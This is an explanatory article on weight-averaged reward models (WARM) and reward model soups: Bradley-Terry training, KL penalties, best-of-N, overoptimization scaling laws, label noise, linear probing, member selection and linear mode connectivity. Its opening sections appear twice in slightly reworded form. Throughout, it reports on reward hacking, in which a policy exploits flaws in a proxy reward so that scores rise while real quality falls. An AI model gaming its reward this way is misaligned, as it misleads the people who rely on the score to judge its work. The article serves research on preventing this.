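# Weight-averaged reward models and reward model soups

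## What is a weight-averaged reward model, and what is it meant to fix?

A weight-averaged reward model is a single neural network made by averaging each parameter (or weight) across several reward models. It is the same size as any one of them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. The best-known weight-averaged model is WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models), from Google DeepMind. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *WARM* as a defence against overoptimization, or reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

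### From preferences to a score

A reward model is trained on preference data. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors labelled the data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gave one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. A comparison records which response the labeller preferred, but not how much better it was. Some developers now prompt a language model to make the comparisons instead.

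The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced, so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y instead of predicting the next piece of text. WARM merges reward models of this scalar kind. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a shift in research from scalar models toward generative reward models, which compare two responses and write out a verdict. When they trained both kinds on the same preferences, the generative model ranked responses much better, but most of that advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning, which requires a number for each response.

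Training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes as dominant in current practice. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler picks the first response:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

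The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives 1.5 to the response the labeler preferred and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the probability of the recorded choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If the second label was a mistake, its gradient is almost three times as large as a correct label's would have been, which is why label noise is harmful.

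The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so a score has no natural zero and is not the probability that a response is good. Developers set the zero by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

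### Two ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely maximize the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

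where π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a given response as the starting model was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the response loses about 0.12 of its score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure (in units called nats) of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training.

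Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is given by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-N becomes impractical at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning does.

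### Overoptimization and how to measure it

Both methods search for outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "optimization amplification" to describe how enough optimization pressure turns small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to change the strength of optimization, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the labelers' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

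Tracing such a curve with human labellers takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, a method most later work has copied. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores for the results. Because the policies are not optimized against the gold score, it can show the point at which the proxy stops being useful. Ramé and colleagues use the same method and call the gold score the "control reward".

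The typical picture has two lines. The proxy score rises throughout, while the gold score rises with it for a time, flattens and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

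The constant b sets how sharply the curve bends down. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and by d = a/b the policy is no better than at the start. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, and more preference data also helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

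Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. Like early stopping, the penalty changed where a policy ended up on the curve of gold score against KL divergence but did not raise the curve. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. If it holds in general, a higher peak gold score has to come from a better reward model.

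More labels would give a better reward model, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest gold score a policy can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow also grows with that logarithm, so ten times as many labels justify at most about 2.3 more nats. This slow growth is a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of existing labels.

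A gold model is still a reward model, though, and Gao and colleagues pointed out that reward models correlate with one another, so results from the synthetic set-up might not carry over to human judges. The set-up also doesn't capture any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Scoring well with a gold model is a useful test of a method, but an easier one than satisfying human labelers like those in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

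### Drift and noise

Ramé and colleagues designed WARM to address two causes of overoptimization. One is the policy's drift away from the text the reward model was trained on. Developers usually collect preference data before reinforcement learning begins, often from models other than the policy, so as training proceeds, the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like that data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and the policy will then lengthen its answers well past the point where that helps. Ramé and colleagues add that reward models can produce more extreme scores on unfamiliar text, which pulls the policy even further from the original data. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset is not a reliable warning, since it may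 correlate poorly with accuracy on the new text.

The other cause is noise in the labels. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). OpenAI's researchers called this "quite high" given the difficulty of the task, while Ramé and colleagues cite the same number as low. It falls within the normal range of 60 to 75% given by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following with four human annotations per pair, found average agreement of 67.0%.

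If every pair had one right answer, and each labeler missed it independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 67% would mean about 21%. The true share could be lower, because some disagreement is surely a difference of taste, in which case neither label is wrong. It could also be higher, because tired labelers who all judge by length or politeness will make the same mistakes, and those mistakes count as agreement.

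Label noise and unfamiliar text probably do different kinds of damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, and the gold score still rose and then fell. So label noise is not necessary for overoptimization. They also worked through a simple case in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for favourable noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score keeps rising. Noise of this sort therefore makes the proxy overstate the gain without ever making the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text. I would not rely too heavily on this distinction, because wrong labels are only one source of error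 in a score and the simple case is highly idealized.

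## What is a weight-averaged reward model, and what is it meant to fix?

A weight-averaged reward model is a single neural network made by averaging each parameter, or weight, across several reward models. It is the same size as any one of them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. The best-known version is WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models), from Google DeepMind. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a defence against overoptimization, also known as reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

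### From preferences to a score

A reward model is trained on preference data. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors labeled the data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gave one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. A comparison records which response the labeler preferred, but not by how much. Some developers now prompt a language model to make the comparisons instead.

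The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, instead of predicting the next piece of text. WARM merges reward models of this kind, called scalar reward models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a shift in research toward generative reward models, which compare two responses and write out a verdict in words. When they trained both kinds on the same preferences, the generative model ranked responses much better, but most of that advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm needs a number for each response.

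Training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes as dominant in current practice. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler picks the first response:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

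The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives 1.5 to the response the labeler preferred and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeler chosen the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Training pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.27 for a label that fits the scores and 0.73 for one that contradicts them. A mistaken label that contradicts the scores therefore pushes almost three times as hard as the correct label would have, which is one reason label noise is harmful.

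The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. This means that a score has no natural zero and is not a probability that the response is good. Developers set the zero by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

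### Two ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rarely maximize the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

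where π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a given response as the starting model was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the response loses about 0.12 of its score. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure (in units called nats) of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in training.

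Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is given by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. At that level, each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so strong optimization with best-of-N soon becomes impractical.

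### Overoptimization and how to measure it

Both methods search for outputs that the reward model scores highly, including outputs it overrates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "optimization amplification" for how strong enough optimization turns small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each policy was optimized, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' preference for the policy's summaries fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' actual preferences.

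Tracing such a curve with human labellers takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. Later studies have copied this method. The "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score of the results. Because the policies aren't optimized against the gold score, it can show when the proxy stops being useful. Ramé and colleagues use the same method under the name "control reward".

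The typical picture has two lines. The proxy score rises throughout, while the gold score rises with it for a time, flattens and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

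The constant b controls how sharply the curve bends down. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and by d = a/b the policy is no better than at the start. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more preference data also helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

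Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. Like early stopping, the penalty determined where on the curve a policy ended up but did not raise the curve. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. The result matters to the case for WARM because, if it holds in general, a higher peak gold score has to come from a better reward model.

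Collecting more labels would improve the reward model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest gold score a policy can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labeled comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow also grows with that logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats. This slow growth is a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of existing labels.

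The gold model is itself a reward model, though, and Gao and colleagues pointed out that reward models correlate with one another, so results from the synthetic set-up might not carry over to human judges. The set-up also doesn't capture any gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want. A good gold score is useful evidence for a method, but it is easier to achieve than a good score from a panel of human labelers.

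### Drift and noise

Ramé and colleagues designed WARM to address two causes of overoptimization, one of which is drift. Developers usually collect preference data before reinforcement learning begins, often from models other than the policy. As training proceeds, the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like that data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and the policy will then lengthen its answers well past the point where that helps. Ramé and colleagues add that reward models can produce more extreme scores on unfamiliar text, which moves the policy even further from the original data. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset is not a dependable warning, since it may correlate poorly with accuracy on the new text.

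The other cause is noise in the labels. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI's researchers called this "quite high" for such a complex task, while Ramé and colleagues cite the same number as low. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical range of agreement at 60 to 75%, and *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark with four human annotations per pair, reports an average of 67.0%.

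If every pair had one right answer, and each labeler missed it independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 67% would mean about 21%. The true share could be lower, because some disagreement is surely a difference of taste, in which case neither label is wrong. It could also be higher, because tired labelers who all fall back on judging by length or politeness will agree on wrong labels, and an agreement rate can't detect those errors.

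Drift and noise probably do different kinds of damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, yet the gold score still rose and then fell. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require label noise. They also worked through a simple case in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of the apparent gain is real. That real gain keeps growing as the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise makes the proxy overstate the improvement but never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text. This division is rough, since wrong labels are only one source of error in a score and real errors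 rarely fit these assumptions.

### Averaging scores or averaging weights

Both of the remedies that Ramé and colleagues compare begin with M reward models, the members, which share a pretrained network and a preference dataset but differ in details of their training. A prediction ensemble keeps the members separate, runs all of them on each response and takes the mean of their scores:

$$r_{\text{ENS}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_{\phi_i}(x,y)$$

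Here φᵢ stands for all the weights of member i. (Coste and colleagues also tried more cautious ways to combine the scores, such as taking the lowest.) Weight averaging takes the mean one step earlier, over the weights themselves, and then runs the one network that results:

$$\phi_{\text{WA}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i, \qquad r_{\text{WA}}(x,y) = r_{\phi_{\text{WA}}}(x,y)$$

An ensemble of five members has to keep five networks in memory and run all five on each response, while the averaged model needs only one network and one run. The two formulas would give identical results if a score were a linear function of the weights. Language models are far from linear, so the averaged network is not guaranteed to work.

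Ramé and colleagues want a reward model to be efficient, reliable and robust. An efficient one needs no more memory or computation than a single model. A reliable one gives scores that stay trustworthy when the policy's outputs drift, and a robust one can learn from inconsistent labels without absorbing the inconsistencies. They think a prediction ensemble improves reliability, but it needs memory and computation in proportion to M, the number of models, and does little about noisy labels, whereas weight averaging achieves all three properties. The efficiency claim follows from the formulas, but the claims about reliability and robustness have to be tested by experiment.

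The term "model soup" comes from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which averaged the weights of fine-tuned networks, mostly image classifiers. A reward model soup is made by averaging the weights of reward models, and WARM is one example. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead averages policies, the models that write responses. It trains several copies of a model by reinforcement learning, each against a different reward, and then mixes their weights. WARM does its averaging before reinforcement learning and produces a model that scores responses.

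## How is a weight-averaged reward model made?

The averaging itself is trivial arithmetic. Most of the work goes into training members whose mean is a good network, since the mean of carelessly trained networks can be worse than any of them. Ramé and colleagues used this procedure for WARM:

1. Take a pretrained language model and train it on good examples of the task (supervised fine-tuning).
2. Replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train that layer alone while the rest of the network stays fixed.
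3. Make several copies and train each one, now including all its weights, on the same preference data. Vary the order of the data and some of the training settings.
4. Measure each copy's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labeled pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, and rank the copies.
5. Average the weights of the best M copies, counting each equally.

The resulting network needs no further training.

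Ramé and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, with posts and candidate summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. For the preference labels, they prompted PaLM-L, a large Google language model, to compare pairs of summaries. The members were copies of PaLM-XXS, a much smaller model, which slides by Ramé and colleagues put at 1 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning lasted 12,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5. The reward model runs had these settings:

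| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 10 |
| Steps per run | 10,000 |
| Comparisons per step (batch size) | 128 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5, 4e-5 or 1e-4 |
| Dropout | 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Starting point | supervised model after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. Dropout is the share of the network's internal values that training randomly sets to zero at each step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. The options in the table allow 18 combinations, so ten runs can't cover them all. Each run processes 1.28 million comparisons, about ten times the number of posts in the dataset. A member therefore probably trains on each label several times and could memorize the mistaken ones.

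### Why the output layer comes first

The second step is linear probing. The layers below the output layer turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, known as features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them. Linear probing freezes the lower layers and finds the best weights for the sum.

A developer could skip this step and start with random weights in the output layer. The first scores would then be meaningless, and training would correct them by changing the output layer and the features at the same time. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can damage good features in simple linear networks.

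In a small example of the kind they analyzed, the right answer for any pair of inputs is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced a feature that computes this sum. The output layer only has to multiply the feature by 1. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing still finds the multiplier 1, so the network is right on every input, including unfamiliar ones where x₂ is not zero.

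Now suppose the multiplier starts at 3, and training adjusts all the weights at once in very small steps. The outputs are three times too large, so training lowers both the multiplier and the feature's coefficient on x₁ until their product is 1. It stops with a multiplier of about 2.85 and a coefficient of about 0.35. The coefficient on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was always zero in the training data and so never affected the error. The network now fits its training data perfectly, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 2.85 instead of 1. If the multiplier had started at 1, there would have been no error and training would not have changed any of the weights.

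Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. On ten test sets that differed from the training data, average accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing, and 68.9% with linear probing followed by fine-tuning. The combination was also slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on data similar to the training data (85.7% against 85.1%). On one dataset of animal photographs, the features changed nearly twenty times less when fine-tuning began from a layer trained by linear probing.

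Linear probing would be worthwhile even without averaging, because a reward model has to score unfamiliar text. Averaging is another reason for it, since members that move less stay closer to one another. WARM also gives every member the same probed layer, including members that start from different checkpoints. In their slides, Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging consistently matched or beat a prediction ensemble "except when no linear probing". They give no figures for this exception, so it's hard to know how much was lost, but it suggests that linear probing is more than a refinement.

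### Close together but not identical

If all the members were identical, their average would be the same network again and the extra training would be wasted. If they were too far apart, the average might not work at all. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put this trade-off into a formula. For squared error, and members that come from the same kind of training process, the expected error of the averaged network is

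$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\Delta^2)$$

The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of infinitely many training runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction varies around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs' predictions vary in the same direction. Δ is the largest distance between a member's weights and the averaged weights, and the last term bounds the error that comes from averaging weights instead of predictions.

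With six members, each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.9, the two middle terms add up to 0.92, so averaging removes only 8% of the variance. With a covariance of 0.5, they add up to 0.58. Less similar members therefore help much more, as long as the last term stays small, but making the members more different tends to increase that term. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, so a mistake that every member makes remains.

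The formula doesn't give the size of the last term for a given network, so the term is little practical help in deciding how far apart the members may be. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues replaced it with a looser requirement, that accuracy should not fall along the straight line between two members. They met it by starting all the runs from the same network and keeping the training settings within a mild range. Song and Zheng's 2026 survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, likewise calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor.

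Wortsman and colleagues found this trade-off in image classifiers. They measured the angle between the directions in which two members had moved from their shared starting point. The closer the angle was to 90 degrees, the more the averaged network tended to gain over the mean accuracy of the two. Varying the learning rate, the random seed or how training images were altered widened the angle. But high learning rates moved some members so far from the starting point that the average was worse than either member. This happened at 1e-4, which is also the highest learning rate in WARM. Learning rates don't carry over from one model and training algorithm to another, so a developer has to find the safe range by trial.

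### Where the differences come from

WARM's members differ in up to three ways. The simplest is that each run trains on the comparisons in a different order. Because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, even runs with identical settings end up with different weights.

The second source is the settings, mainly the learning rate and dropout. This requires no extra training if the developer was going to try several settings anyway. Developers usually keep only the best model from such a search, whereas a soup uses some of the others.

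The third source of difference among the members is their starting point. Ramé and colleagues saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and started each reward model from one of the three. The later checkpoints are more specialized in summarizing, so the members begin with somewhat different features. They call this method Baklava, after the diamond shape in their diagram, where the training paths spread out from one supervised run and meet again in the average.

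Baklava adapts an idea from image classification and uses less compute. In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained copies of one pretrained network on several auxiliary tasks, trained each copy on the target task, and then averaged their weights. This worked better than averaging the copies before training on the target task, and they attributed this to early averaging losing the copies' diversity before the target task could benefit from it. Baklava also averages at the end, but it doesn't need auxiliary tasks because its starting checkpoints are saved during a supervised run that the developer needs anyway.

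Ramé and colleagues warn that starting from a checkpoint too early in supervised fine-tuning would drastically reduce the reward model's accuracy. The 8,000-step checkpoint was evidently late enough, because the third most accurate of their ten reward models started from it. The most accurate started from the 12,000-step checkpoint.

Ramé and colleagues also tried a much cheaper method, which was to train one reward model and average checkpoints from that single run. It needs one training run instead of M, and it had worked well for image classifiers. For reward models the results were worse. With checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000, the average gained less than it did with two separate runs. Early checkpoints were too inaccurate to include, and late ones were too similar to one another to help. This fits the formula above, since checkpoints of one run share their settings, data order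 and starting point, and so have a high covariance. WARM therefore uses only the final checkpoint of each reward model run. (Baklava avoids the problem because it takes its checkpoints from the supervised run, and every one of them then goes through its own full reward model training.)

### Which members to average

After training ten members, the developer has to decide how many to average and which ones. Averaging all of them, which Wortsman and colleagues call a uniform soup, requires no selection, but a few bad members can make the result worse. WARM instead averages the M most accurate members, so with M = 6 it averages the top six.

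To test this rule, Ramé and colleagues added members to the average one at a time in five different orders: from best to worst, from worst to best, the best one first and the rest at random, and two fully random orders. They concluded that going from best to worst is a reliable heuristic. The order makes only a small difference, as all the accuracies they plotted lie roughly between 75% and 77%. With M = 10, all five orders produce the same network and therefore the same accuracy.

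The rule still doesn't set M or test whether a new member improves the average. Wortsman and colleagues' greedy soup does both. It also ranks the members by accuracy and starts with the best. It then tries adding each remaining member in turn, measures the new average's accuracy on held-out data, and keeps the addition only if accuracy has not fallen. On the held-out data, the result can't be less accurate than the best single member. With ten reward models, the procedure would take ten evaluations and no training.

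Wortsman and colleagues compared the two soups on 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, which they had fine-tuned on the ImageNet dataset:

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 models. It did better than the uniform soup on familiar data but slightly worse on shifted data, perhaps because the greedy procedure picks models by their accuracy on familiar images. Ramé and colleagues speculate that a greedy soup could improve WARM further, but they did not report trying one. The CLIP results make me less confident that it would, because a reward model has to handle shifted data during reinforcement learning, though much would depend on the data used to select the models.

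The data used to choose members is a weak point in the WARM experiments. Ramé and colleagues ranked the ten members on their out-of-distribution test set of 92,000 summary pairs, and later reported accuracy on the same set. The test of the five orders has this problem too, since it uses the same pairs to decide which members are best and to show that starting with the best works. Wortsman and colleagues set aside about 2% of the ImageNet training data and chose members on that rather than on the test sets.

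The direct effect on the accuracy figures is probably small. With 92,000 independent pairs and an accuracy near 76%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. Even if all ten members were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one would inflate its accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The effect also shouldn't favor WARM much over the alternatives, because the single models and the prediction ensemble come from the same ranking.

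I think the more serious issue is that the test set's summaries come from several versions of PaLM-XS, the model that WARM later trains as a policy, and some of those versions had already been through reinforcement learning. The ranking therefore favors members that do well on text resembling what the policy will write. A developer who has only the original preference data would instead have to rank members on held-out pairs from that data, such as the about 5% of posts that Ramé and colleagues reserved for validation, which is a less dependable guide.

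## Why can separately fine-tuned networks be averaged at all?

The average of two accurate neural networks is usually useless. A network with only four weights is enough to show why. It has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. The hidden weights are 1 and −1. The output layer subtracts the second unit's result from the first, so its weights are also 1 and −1. The network computes

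$$\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x) = x$$

For x = 3, the hidden units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they give 0 and 3, and the output is −3.

Swapping the two units gives hidden weights of −1 and 1 and output weights of −1 and 1. The swapped network adds the same two terms in the other order, so it still outputs x. But each of its weights is the negative of the matching weight in the original network, so all four weights in their average are zero, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Unequal mixtures have smaller errors. If λ (the interpolation coefficient) is the share of the second network, the mixture outputs (1 − 2λ)²x, which is a quarter of the correct output at λ = 0.25.

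A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and the layers of a language model have thousands of units. Two networks trained from different random starting points are unlikely to put the same feature in the same position, so averaging them combines unrelated weights. Yet Ramé and colleagues averaged up to ten reward models without any reordering, and the averaged model worked.

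### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging works when the networks have a property called linear mode connectivity. (A "mode" here is a trained network, seen as a point in the space of all possible weights.) Ramé and colleagues define it by pairwise accuracy. Two reward models with weights φ₁ and φ₂ are linearly connected on a dataset D if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Acc}\big(r_{(1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2}, D\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(r_{\phi_1}, D) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(r_{\phi_2}, D)$$

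If the first model is 76% accurate and the second 74%, an equal mixture has to reach at least 75%, and a mixture with λ = 0.25 at least 75.5%.

Many other studies measure the height of a barrier, which is the most by which the loss on the line between two networks exceeds the matching mix of their own losses:

$$\text{barrier}(\phi_1,\phi_2) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big) - \big((1-\lambda)L(\phi_1)+\lambda L(\phi_2)\big)\Big]$$

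L is the loss, and two networks are connected if the barrier between them is zero or close to it. Both definitions compare the mixture's performance with a weighted mean of the two networks' performance, so an averaged network can satisfy both and still perform worse than the better of the two.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can miss damage that would show up in the loss. If the toy network were a reward model, mixing in 25% of its swapped copy would shrink every score to a quarter of its size but leave every ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would then count four times as much relative to the scores. A developer who noticed the shrinkage could correct for it by lowering the penalty's coefficient, β.

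### Networks with a shared history

The formal study of this property began with image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They measured the error along the straight line between the two networks' weights, and counted the networks as connected if the rise in error, called the barrier, was below 2%.

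When the two copies separated at the very start of training, the error along the line between their final weights rose as high as that of random guessing, even though they had started with identical weights. This rise disappeared when they separated later, after the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and about 20% for the larger ResNet-50. From then on, the random order of the data still changed the final weights, but the error stayed low along the line between them.

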